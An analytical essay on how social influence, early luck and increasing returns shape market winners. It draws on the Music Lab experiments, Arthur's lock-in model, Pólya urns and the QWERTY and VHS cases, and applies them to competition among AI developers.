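Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They recruited 14,341 participants, most of them American teenagers and young adults, and gave them all the same 48 songs to choose from. The researchers left out bands that toured widely or had a large following online, so that participants would not already know which songs were hits. A student radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised nothing on it.

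The website randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned each of the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with its download counts at zero and ran separately from the others. Because the worlds also had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, they were eight runs of one market.

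The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners knew nothing about each other's choices. This share reflects the tastes of these particular listeners as much as the songs themselves, but imitation cannot have affected it.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the first version (7,149 participants), the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second (7,192 participants), each world listed its songs in one column from most to least downloaded, so the most popular songs were also the easiest to find.

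### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues needed one number for how unequal the songs' success was within a world, and another for how much success differed between worlds. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient. If there are *n* songs and song *i* has a share *m*ᵢ of all downloads, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / 2*n*

The sum runs over every ordered pair of songs. *G* is 0 if all the songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one of many songs gets all the downloads. Like the HHI, it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which songs have them.

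To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's shares in different worlds. The unpredictability *u*ᵢ of song *i* is the difference between its shares in two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds (28 pairs for eight worlds). The market's unpredictability *U* is the average of *u*ᵢ over all songs. An example with three songs and two worlds shows how the two measures differ.

| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Gini |
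|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| World 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | |

The average difference is *U* = 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Someone who had seen only World 1 could predict World 2's concentration exactly but would pick the wrong winner.

*U* corresponds to the inherent unpredictability term in the variance formula, E[Var(*S* | *C*)], though it uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even without imitation. To measure this background noise, the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and calculated *U* for the halves. Only unpredictability above that level counts as an effect of social influence.

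*U* can be positive even when the same song wins in every world. If World 2 had shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, song A would lead in both worlds and *U* would be 0.07.

### What happened in the eight worlds

Social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group, and unpredictability (*U*) was higher between worlds than between random halves of that group. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, where the order of the list strengthened the social signal.

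Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "almost any other result is possible", as Salganik and colleagues put it. The best songs varied most in market share, while songs of middling quality varied most in rank. So someone who could judge quality perfectly could have identified the songs most likely to succeed, but would have had trouble predicting how popular each would become.

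They conjecture that experts fail to predict hits because there is a limit to what anyone can know in advance, not because the experts are incompetent. Their results also suggest why hits look inevitable afterwards. The more people in one world knew about each other's choices, the more their tastes seemed to agree, and someone who saw only that world would have thought the agreement reflected the quality of the songs.

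Influence worked mainly by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data by separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it after listening. Popularity affected only the decision to listen. That was enough to shape the outcome because participants listened to so few songs. The average participant played fewer than four of the 48, and half played no more than one.

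Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence would be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions. They also made two predictions that they did not test. They expected inequality and unpredictability to both rise if there were more songs, and inequality to fall but unpredictability to rise if the songs were closer in quality.

### A chart turned upside down

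If popularity creates more popularity, songs falsely shown as popular should become popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this with 12,207 new participants. In two worlds, they let accurate download counts build up and then inverted the chart, swapping the positions and counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. Each real download after that added to the false counts.

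For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the false popularity did not last across the whole market. The deception also made popularity match appeal less closely and reduced total downloads. If the chart mainly affects which songs people try, as Krumme and colleagues found, downloads probably fell because the false chart led many people to songs they didn't enjoy.

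*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed these data by comparing the songs in each pair. The inversion had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 that song's advantage shrank. Even the song that had fallen from first place to last was catching up. It received more of the later downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with the original finding, because a bad song could gain from its false popularity and still lose ground to a better one.

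### Random success on real websites

Music Lab's visitors chose free songs in an artificial market, but later researchers tested the same idea on websites where people had their own reasons to choose carefully. In a 2014 study, van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil gave randomly chosen users of four websites a small success and tracked what happened to them. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for instance, they donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no backers. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the experiments, and a summary from the State University of New York (SUNY) supplies some of the results in this table.

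| Website | Random early success | Later success counted | With the boost | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | Any further donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | "Very helpful" two weeks later | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award for editing | Another award within five months | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures | Any further signature | 66% | 52% |

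The Kickstarter projects with a boost received 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the others. The boosts were assigned at random, so quality cannot explain the gap.

Bigger boosts added little in a second Kickstarter experiment. Other donors gave to 32% of projects that received nothing from the researchers, 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four. The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt later pointed out that the boosted projects were no more likely to reach their funding goals. The petition results were also weak at first, but van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that experiment with 400 nearly identical petitions and found that the more signatures they added, the more people signed.

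In the largest experiment of this kind, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied opinions on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. They manipulated the scores of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments began with one extra vote up, some with one extra vote down, and the rest with neither. Their paper, *Social influence bias* (2013), found that a single false vote up made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average.

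A false vote down had no lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, it attracted more votes down but even more votes up, as if readers were correcting an injustice. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, also reports that the false votes changed how people voted, and finds little sign that they drew in different voters instead. Herding on this site therefore inflated reputations much more readily than it destroyed them, though its strength varied by topic.

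### When a false lead corrects itself

All these experiments show that popularity affects choices. Whether an undeserved lead lasts is a separate question, and van de Rijt gives an exact condition for it. Suppose that people choose in turn between A and B, and that most would choose B if they knew nothing about each other. For A to stay ahead by imitation alone,

chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of choices so far

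Suppose A has 90% of choices by accident, and this lead raises the share of new people who choose A from 35% to 60%. Even with this large effect, A's overall share falls, because 60% is less than 90%. The next people see a smaller lead, so fewer of them choose A, and its share keeps falling until B overtakes it.

Van de Rijt found this pattern in many experiments, including Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one person had given the right answer. Errors that spread so weakly would die out in a longer chain of people.

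Song rankings in the Music Lab worlds also generally came to match quality more closely over time. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' rankings in each half with their quality. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 expected if people chose independently. In the second, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, well short of the expected 0.75, and in one of the eight worlds it fell. Listing songs by popularity seems to have slowed the improvement, and the experiment ended too early to show whether the correlation would have reached the expected level.

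To see how the process ends, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between paired options, such as wallpapers, artworks or invented election candidates. Among people who saw no counts of earlier choices, the less popular option in each pair received 31% to 41% of choices. Van de Rijt gave that option an artificial lead of more than 100 choices to fewer than 10, or about 93% of the total. The more popular option overtook it in all seven pairs.

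The result changed in another version, where each participant saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked A, the participant had no choice and the computer recorded another A. The less popular option then stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt concludes that inferior winners usually survive because people never get to try the alternatives, rather than because they are eager to follow a crowd.

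In other experiments, the worse option has won even when people could see both. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) attributes the conflicting results to a jump in an option's chance of being chosen as soon as it takes the lead. This jump can occur because some people follow the majority whether it is 51% or 95%. The worse option can stay ahead for good if the jump is larger than the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular.

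If 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular, *d* = 0.10. Half of the jump *M* occurs on each side of the tie. With *M* = 0.20, A's chance of being chosen rises from 45% to 55% once it is slightly ahead, which is enough to sustain a small lead. With *M* = 0.06, it rises only to 48%, and the lead disappears.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three sets of experiments. The worse option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of the 28 questions where *M* exceeded *d*, and for only 5 of the other 29. Most of these cases came from a study of political statements in which participants saw whether more Democrats or more Republicans had agreed so far, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more in at least one run.

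The rule may look more accurate than it is, because some runs had only 100 participants. When two options are nearly equal, the worse one will sometimes finish such a short run ahead by chance, though it would lose the lead if the run continued. Still, the rule fits both kinds of result, and it identifies what matters in a new market, which is how strongly people react to a narrow lead and how large a difference in quality that reaction has to overcome. It also allows a stable lead of 55% to 45%, whereas most theories of imitation predict that one option takes nearly the whole market.

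### How the order of a list can decide the winner

Music Lab's second experiment ranked songs by popularity, but a website can choose another order. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) used mathematics and simulations to study the consequences of that choice. It modelled a market in which people first pick a product to try and then decide whether to buy it, which *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence* calls a trial-offer market.

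A simplified example shows why the order of a list matters. Suppose product A has 80% of past sales and product B has 20%, and people try products in proportion to past sales. Of those who try A, 40% buy it, and of those who try B, 60% do, so B is better. With no list, B gets 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 sales for every 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 that A gets. Now suppose that putting a product at the top of a list triples the number of people who try it.

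| Product in the top place | B's share of new sales |
|---|---|
| Neither | 27% |
| A, because it is more popular | 11% |
| B, because it is better | 53% |

B's past share was 20%, so it catches up if there is no list, falls further behind if the list is ordered by popularity, and quickly takes the lead if the list is ordered by quality. The people are equally inclined to imitate in all three cases.

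*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that a market that ranks products by quality tends towards a monopoly by the best product, which makes the winner predictable. Imitation then speeds up the best product's success. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that the most profitable way to run such a market, which uses information about quality, does better on average than any policy that hides popularity. However, the website's owners have to know which product is best, and Music Lab's owners could know this only because they had an independent group.

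The outcome also depends on how quickly attention grows with popularity. In the example, a product with four times the sales gets four times the trials. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) examines markets where attention grows less than proportionally with sales. It shows that if the order of the list is fixed, the market always settles at the same shares, and luck affects only how long that takes. For instance, if trials rise with the square root of past sales and neither product has a better place in the list, B ends with 69% of sales and A with 31%, whichever product was ahead at the start.

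Popularity can even be useful when trying things takes effort. In the model in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, people choose by popularity with some probability and otherwise by quality. A little attention to popularity raises the average quality of what they choose if exploring takes some effort. The same attention lowers quality if they can easily explore many items or if they look only at the few most popular ones.

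### From songs to AI models

The argument that the leading AI developer owes its position partly to luck has four premises:

- People who choose an AI product know what others use, and this affects their choice.
- The leading products are close enough in quality for that influence to outweigh the difference.
- Accidents help to decide who gets ahead early.
- Neither experience nor new products remove an early lead.

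If all four premises are true, rerunning the market from November 2022 would produce different leaders, and no forecaster could have known which. AI products differ from free songs in ways that affect each one of these premises.

**Influence on the choice.** Music Lab's visitors needed guidance because they had 48 songs to choose from. There are only a few leading chatbots, and a curious person can try three in an afternoon. Salganik and colleagues' prediction implies that a market with so few products should be more predictable. Van de Rijt's work is closer to the chatbot market because people chose between two options, and false leads disappeared as long as people could see both. Price is another reason to expect less imitation among businesses, since a company that will spend millions on tokens can afford to test several models first.

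But the Arena data implied that it takes roughly 80 answers per model to learn which chatbot is best, which is too many for an afternoon, and many people never try a second product. We need usage data to tell whether people actually follow one another.

AI agents may also come to make some of these choices, as they could select software and suppliers for their users. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with 168,480 agents running on 13 different models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved further from their independent judgments than people's choices had. The average distance, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of shares, was nine times the human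 figure when agents saw only counts and four times when they saw a ranked list. The agents were also less able than people to correct a false start.

More capable models herded less. With a ranked list, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents may be even more predictable. Hashemi and colleagues warn against giving the human comparison too much weight, because people heard the songs and chose downloads, while the agents only read the words.

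Outsiders can measure part of an AI model's quality with benchmarks and blind votes, whereas a song has no quality apart from what listeners think of it. Published rankings give buyers something like the quality-ordered list in the trial-offer models, and probably make it hard for a clearly inferior AI model to win.

Rankings help much less in choosing among the leaders, because their scores are so close. In the terms of Gelastopoulos and colleagues, *d* is small for an ordinary user who cannot tell the top three assistants apart, so even a mild tendency to follow the majority could sustain a leader. But *d* is larger for a programmer who runs the code, and for a buyer who processes billions of tokens and can get them elsewhere at a fifth of the price. This premise is therefore most plausible for consumer chatbots and least plausible for coding and bulk processing.

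**Accidents at the start.** All the songs in Music Lab started together with zero downloads, so only the tastes of the first few visitors could put one ahead. AI developers started at different times, with different amounts of money, staff and computing power. In every rerun from November 2022, OpenAI would have ChatGPT ready before its rivals had an equivalent. That head start may have been lucky as seen from 2020, but by the end of 2022 it was known, and a well-informed forecaster could have taken it into account.

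It also meant that for a time most of the public knew of only one such product. This resembles the version of van de Rijt's experiment in which people could choose only what earlier participants had chosen, and undeserved leads sometimes lasted. Chance could play a larger part in later events. For example, few people could have foreseen a year earlier the dispute over OpenAI's military agreement that helped Claude in March 2026.

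Repeated use should help correct a lead that a product doesn't deserve. A Music Lab visitor took part once, while an AI user may ask thousands of questions and can leave a disappointing product at any time. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity stopped mattering once people had heard a song, and it may also matter less to someone who has used an assistant for a year. But experience with one assistant reveals little about the others, and a satisfied user has no reason to look for a slightly better one and so never tries it.

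AI models differ from songs most in that they are quickly replaced. Music Lab used the same 48 songs throughout, so a lucky song kept its downloads to the end. An AI model usually leads in quality for only a few weeks, and its successor starts with no users. If popularity belonged only to individual models, the effect of early luck would soon disappear as new models were released.

*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,008 participants and 128 separate markets, in which new products kept arriving. Each participant looked at the 12 newest images in a market, picked one, changed some of its pixels and added the result to the market. Every image dropped out after 12 rounds. In half of the markets, participants could also see how often others had picked each image. Success was more unequal in those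 markets, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 in the others. Their images were also less varied, and the influence of the first image lasted longer.

Popularity still had an effect despite turnover, because people made new images out of popular old ones. Showing popularity counts did not clearly make the images worse overall. Independent raters found the images in markets with the counts less attractive and less creative for the first 48 of 60 rounds, but the difference then narrowed and may have reversed.

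Early luck can also help a producer's later work succeed. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* cites a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the cut-off won about twice as much in later competitions as those who scored just below it. The two groups were almost equally good, and each later application was a new piece of work.

As a rough calculation, suppose a lottery every six months decided which of three equally good developers had the most popular assistant. The chance that the same developer would win all eight lotteries in four years is (1/3)⁷, or about 1 in 2,200. ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers through dozens of new models. If luck gave it that lead, something must have carried the advantage from each model to the next, such as a familiar name, users' habits or a benefit that grows with the number of users.

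## Increasing returns and lock-in: the theory and the record of earlier technologies

A network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, can protect an early lead even against a better product. Suppose someone picks a messaging app because all their friends have it. If they want to write to those friends, a better app is of little use to them until the friends move too. But if they only took their friends' choice as a sign that the app is good, which is social influence, a week with a better app may change their mind.

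The two differ in whether the product's usefulness depends on other people using it. If all the other users vanished without anyone noticing, a telephone would be useless, but a song from the Music Lab experiments would sound the same.

Network effects can also be indirect. People who write software prefer the operating system with the most users, and users prefer the one with the most software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products* gives this as one reason Linux, which is free, has not taken more users from Windows. Increasing returns can also arise without any link between users. Aircraft makers, for example, learn from every hour their planes fly, so later buyers get a better plane.

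The false leads in van de Rijt's experiments shrank because they did not improve the worse option. With increasing returns, a lead makes a product more useful or cheaper, so even someone who knows everything about both products can be right to choose the more popular one.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how such benefits can let chance determine which technology dominates. In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment, and never switch. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and half (type S) prefer B. If *x* people have adopted A so far and *y* have adopted B, the payoffs are as follows.

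| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter (*a*₁ > *b*₁) | *a*₁ + *r* × *x* | *b*₁ + *r* × *y* |
| S-adopter (*b*₂ > *a*₂) | *a*₂ + *s* × *x* | *b*₂ + *s* × *y* |

Here *a* and *b* are what a technology is worth to an adopter when nobody else has it, and *r* and *s* are what each earlier adopter adds. An S-adopter chooses A, despite preferring B, if *a*₂ + *s* × *x* > *b*₂ + *s* × *y*. Rearranged, the condition is

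*x* − *y* > (*b*₂ − *a*₂) / *s*

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the S-adopters' preference for B divided by the strength of increasing returns. Once A's lead exceeds that number, both types choose A, so the lead can only grow and B never gets another customer. Likewise, B locks in the market if its lead exceeds (*a*₁ − *b*₁) / *r*.

For example, suppose each type values its favourite at $50 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds $10 to its value. A lead of five adopters leaves the other type indifferent, and a lead of six locks in the market. Until then, A's lead rises by one whenever an R-adopter arrives and falls by one whenever an S-adopter does, and the two are equally likely. Each technology wins half the time, and lock-in takes 36 adoptions on average.

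Coin-tossing mathematics also gives the odds in uneven contests. If A needs a lead of *U* to lock in the market and B needs a lead of *L*, A wins with probability *L* / (*L* + *U*). Suppose R-adopters now value A at $100 more than B, and nothing else changes. B then needs a lead of 11 and A still needs 6, so A wins with probability 11/17, or 65%. A is the better technology overall, since R-adopters gain more if it wins than S-adopters lose, but B still takes the whole market in 35% of reruns.

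Luck matters much less if most people prefer the same technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, includes a formula for unequal numbers of the two types. In the first example, the formula gives A a 92% chance of winning if 60% of adopters are type R. If each earlier adopter adds $5 instead of $10, the chance rises to 99%, because the contest lasts longer and a short run of luck is less likely to settle it.

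The order in which adopters arrive determines the final market shares only when returns are increasing. If returns were constant, R-adopters would always choose A and S-adopters would always choose B, so the market would end up split evenly whatever order they arrived in. The split would also be even if popularity made a technology less attractive, for instance by using up the best sites for hydroelectric dams.

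The forecaster in Arthur's model knows every preference and payoff, and lacks only the order in which people will arrive. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article, treats "small events" such as this order as beyond the observer's knowledge, and accepts that someone with infinitely detailed information could predict the winner. No real forecaster has that information, so in practice the uncertainty cannot be eliminated in advance, but it does not last long. In the first example, a technology three adopters ahead has a 75% chance of winning, and one six ahead is certain to win.

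Arthur simplified the model in ways that matter for real markets. In it, the technologies have no owners who could cut prices to win early customers. Adopters look only at past choices, although Arthur notes that expectations about future choices can make lock-in more likely. If the benefits of adoption eventually level off, both technologies may survive.

### Pólya's urn and the strength of feedback

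Arthur's model always ends in monopoly. In a simpler model, Pólya's urn, luck can set market shares without producing a monopoly. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours are products and the balls are customers, each new customer chooses a product with a probability equal to its current market share.

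After two draws, the urn has gained two red balls with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, two black balls with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. For any number of draws, every possible number of red balls drawn is equally likely. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* red balls has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!, whatever the order, and there are *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1 / (*n* + 1) for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

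Red's share therefore settles down in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 100% (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Each colour has a 20% chance of ending up with more than 80%, so the chance that one of them does is 40%. All of this variation is inherent unpredictability, since every run starts from the same two balls.

The first few draws have the most influence on the final shares. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the chance that either ends above 80% falls from 40% to about 0.3%. If it starts with five red balls and one black, red finishes with the majority 97% of the time. A forecaster who sees the market after a few customers have chosen can therefore do much better than one who predicts from the start.

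The two colours are equally good, and popularity attracts customers in exact proportion. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe what happens when either assumption fails. In a standard version, the chance that the next customer chooses a product is proportional to

*α* × *k*^*β*

where *k* is the number of customers the product already has, *α* is its own attractiveness, and *β* is the strength of feedback.

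| Strength of feedback | Products equally good | One product better |
|---|---|---|
| Less than proportional (*β* between 0 and 1) | Equal shares | Fixed shares, with the better product ahead |
| Proportional (*β* = 1) | Random shares | The better product's share approaches 100% |
| More than proportional (*β* > 1) | One product takes over at random | One product takes over, but not always the better one |

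The better product therefore wins eventually unless feedback is more than proportional, but this can take a very long time. Suppose feedback is proportional, one product is 10% more attractive, and neither is luckier early on. The better product would then have about 78% of the market when it had a million customers of its own, and 87% when it had a billion.

When feedback is stronger, the earliest sales decide which product wins. If *β* = 2 and two equally good products have one customer each, the product that wins the next customer has a 54% chance of winning every later customer too. Even a product 10% less attractive than its rival wins every customer in 24% of runs. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the winner becomes predictable again if the market is already large when the forecast is made, because market shares at that point almost determine the outcome.

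In both models, each product's quality is fixed. If a rival could keep improving in Arthur's model, it might still never overcome the leader's advantage from its users, because every new adopter of A adds another $10 to that advantage. In reality, the benefits of a larger following usually level off. If A's larger following can never be worth more than $300 to an adopter, an S-adopter who prefers B by $50 will choose B again once B has improved by more than $250 relative to A. The leader can improve as well, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky note that past sales help to pay for development. So lock-in can end if the benefits of size level off and a rival gets far enough ahead, but a series of small improvements that the leader soon matches will not end it.

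### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists have argued for forty years about whether such lock-in happens, mostly over one case, the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur's working paper, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that typewriters with an alphabetical keyboard jammed. He rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions, and the new top row began with QWERTY. Remington built about 1,000 of these machines. Employers then bought QWERTY typewriters, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, long after improved machines had removed the original reason for it.

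*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard a famous example of a market settling on an inferior standard. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s that some reports put at 35% faster. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it recovered the cost of retraining within ten days, and concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". Dvorak machines stayed rare because few typists knew the layout, which in turn gave typists little reason to learn it.

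Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the records of typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. If they are right, QWERTY's history shows only that the first standard survived, which is unsurprising if it was as good as any other.

Later work has not settled the matter. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and computer searches to check several of the supposed myths about QWERTY, and strongly supported David and Arthur. But Kay cites speed gains for Dvorak of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, far below 35%. Galbraith and Kay (2025) dispute that QWERTY was inefficient at all.

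The size of Dvorak's speed advantage matters more than whether it has one. Suppose retraining takes 40 hours and a person types for two hours a day. A 5% gain in speed saves just under six minutes a day, so the typist would need about 420 working days to recover the time spent retraining. With a 35% gain, it would take 77. If the lower estimates are correct, many typists would be right not to retrain. Any modern computer can also switch to Dvorak in its settings, so a shortage of machines no longer explains why so few people use it. QWERTY may well be an example of lock-in, but it is poor evidence that lock-in can preserve a product that is much worse than its rivals.

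### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the argument over QWERTY arose because "path dependence" could mean several things. Five years after their article on the keyboard, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three meanings in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They illustrated them with the competing home video recorder formats, Sony's Beta and JVC's VHS.

| Degree | What it means | How VHS's victory would fit |
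|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but did no harm | The formats were equally good, and one had to win |
| Second | The outcome was worse, but nobody could have known at the time | Beta later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee |
| Third | The outcome was worse, and a feasible remedy existed | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each failed to realise that the others did too |

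Only a remediable mistake, the third degree, shows that a market has failed. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such mistakes should be rare, and they use one of Arthur's examples to explain why. In it, technology A gives its first adopter a return of 10 and B gives 4, but B improves faster and is the better choice if more than thirty people will eventually adopt it. Arthur's adopters all choose A because each considers only the immediate return.

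Liebowitz and Margolis argue that whether the market fails depends on who knows these numbers. If everybody knows them, and everyone benefits from later adopters, people can foresee that B will be better and choose it together. If nobody knows them, choosing A was an honest mistake that no policy could have prevented. The market fails only if somebody knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it. The owner of B normally could profit, by subsidising early adopters and recovering the money from later ones.

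The weak point in this argument is the subsidy, which B's owner has to pay before anyone knows whether the plan will work. A's owner can offer subsidies too, and a small firm with a better product may not find investors willing to fund years of losses. The argument also doesn't apply to a technology nobody owns, such as an unpatented keyboard layout.

Whether a market has failed makes no difference to forecasting, because an efficient outcome can also be unpredictable. Arthur's working paper begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have no preference between the left and right sides of the road. They will all end up on one side, but nobody can say in advance which. Neither side is better, so either outcome is efficient. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about every case of supposed market failure, the winners could still have won by luck.

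Their category of honest mistakes is also hard to apply, as they acknowledge, because nobody can test whether a rejected technology would have turned out better. Electric or steam cars, for example, might be better than petrol cars today if engineers had spent the whole twentieth century improving them. A technology's quality depends partly on how many people have used it, so the winner's superiority now is weak evidence that it was superior at the start.

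### How VHS overtook Beta

Video recorders have a network effect, because people with the same format can exchange tapes and rent the same films. Arthur cited them as a market in which two formats started at about the same time and early luck tilted the balance. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the formats did not start together. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years before RCA introduced VHS machines there in the summer of 1977.

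Sony had chosen a cassette for Beta the size of a paperback, which held an hour of tape. JVC chose a larger one for VHS that held two hours. RCA wanted its machines to record whole football games, and its first VHS machine could run for four hours. Zenith, which sold Beta machines, lowered its price to $996 to undercut RCA's $1,000, but within months VHS was selling more. By the middle of 1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Beta's worldwide share had fallen to 12%.

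Beta did not have the better picture either. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two favored VHS, one favored Beta, and one found no difference. Whenever one format increased its recording time, the other followed, but VHS always stayed ahead because its cassette was larger.

This is strong evidence that a head start and a network effect do not guarantee victory. But most households had yet to buy their first recorder, so Beta's lead in users was small compared with the sales still to come. In terms of Arthur's model, VHS arrived before Beta had reached the barrier. Once VHS was far ahead, lengthening Beta's tapes no longer helped Sony.

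### Better platforms in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researchers can decide which product is better, which removes that question from dispute. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two platforms that became more valuable as others joined. One platform was designed to be worse, and in some markets it started with a monopoly. In standard theory, everyone could settle on either platform, since nobody gains from switching alone. But participants never got stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty markets, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009).

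Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced this result almost perfectly, then raised some of the payoffs that participants received when they were not all on the same platform. This made the result disappear, even though it did not change which platform was best for everyone or which was safer for someone unsure what the others would choose. Standard theory gives little reason to expect such a change to matter.

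So people can coordinate on a better platform, but whether they do depends on details a forecaster might easily overlook. Laboratory experiments also favor good products more than most markets do, because participants can see that one platform pays more, whereas buyers of real products have to find out which is better.

Switching was also easy in these experiments. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, presents a related model in which two people search for compatible platforms without knowing whether they have found them. They stay where they are as long as they are optimistic enough, and are more likely to move when switching costs are lower. High switching costs can therefore keep two people in a bad match even when both would prefer a better one.

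### Did the best software win?

The largest study of real markets suggests that quality matters more than an early lead. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) traced market shares in 19 categories of hardware, software and online services, and judged quality from reviews in computer magazines. Market leadership changed often, usually soon after a different product became the best. If network effects protected early leaders, such changes would be rare and the best-reviewed product would often remain in second place. In a later summary, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) report that better entrants came to dominate within three to five years.

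Network effects even helped better products in some of these markets. This fits the models, because increasing returns amplify any lead, including one that a product gains by being better. If informed buyers move first and others follow them, a better entrant takes over faster than it would if each person chose independently.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, a commentary published with the original study, calls the evidence for software compelling, although much economic theory implies that network effects can keep better products out. However, some of the link between quality and success may run from success to quality, because reviewers may have been kinder to products already gaining customers, and companies with growing sales could afford to improve their products. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because quality usually changed first. The study also included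 only products good enough to attract reviews and customers, so it cannot show how many better ones failed before anybody noticed them.

In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) repeated the analysis with US video games from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that both quality and network effects influence market share, but found that their importance changes over a product generation. When a new generation of consoles arrives, everybody has to buy a new machine and developers have to write new games, so the old leader loses much of its advantage. Later in the generation, buyers can see which console has the games they want.

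Other leaders fell when an outside change forced their customers to choose again. WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3 were the standard word processor and spreadsheet on older personal computers. Both had large installed bases, but they lost to Microsoft's products as customers moved to Windows. Microsoft also made Windows, so the outcome did not depend on quality alone.

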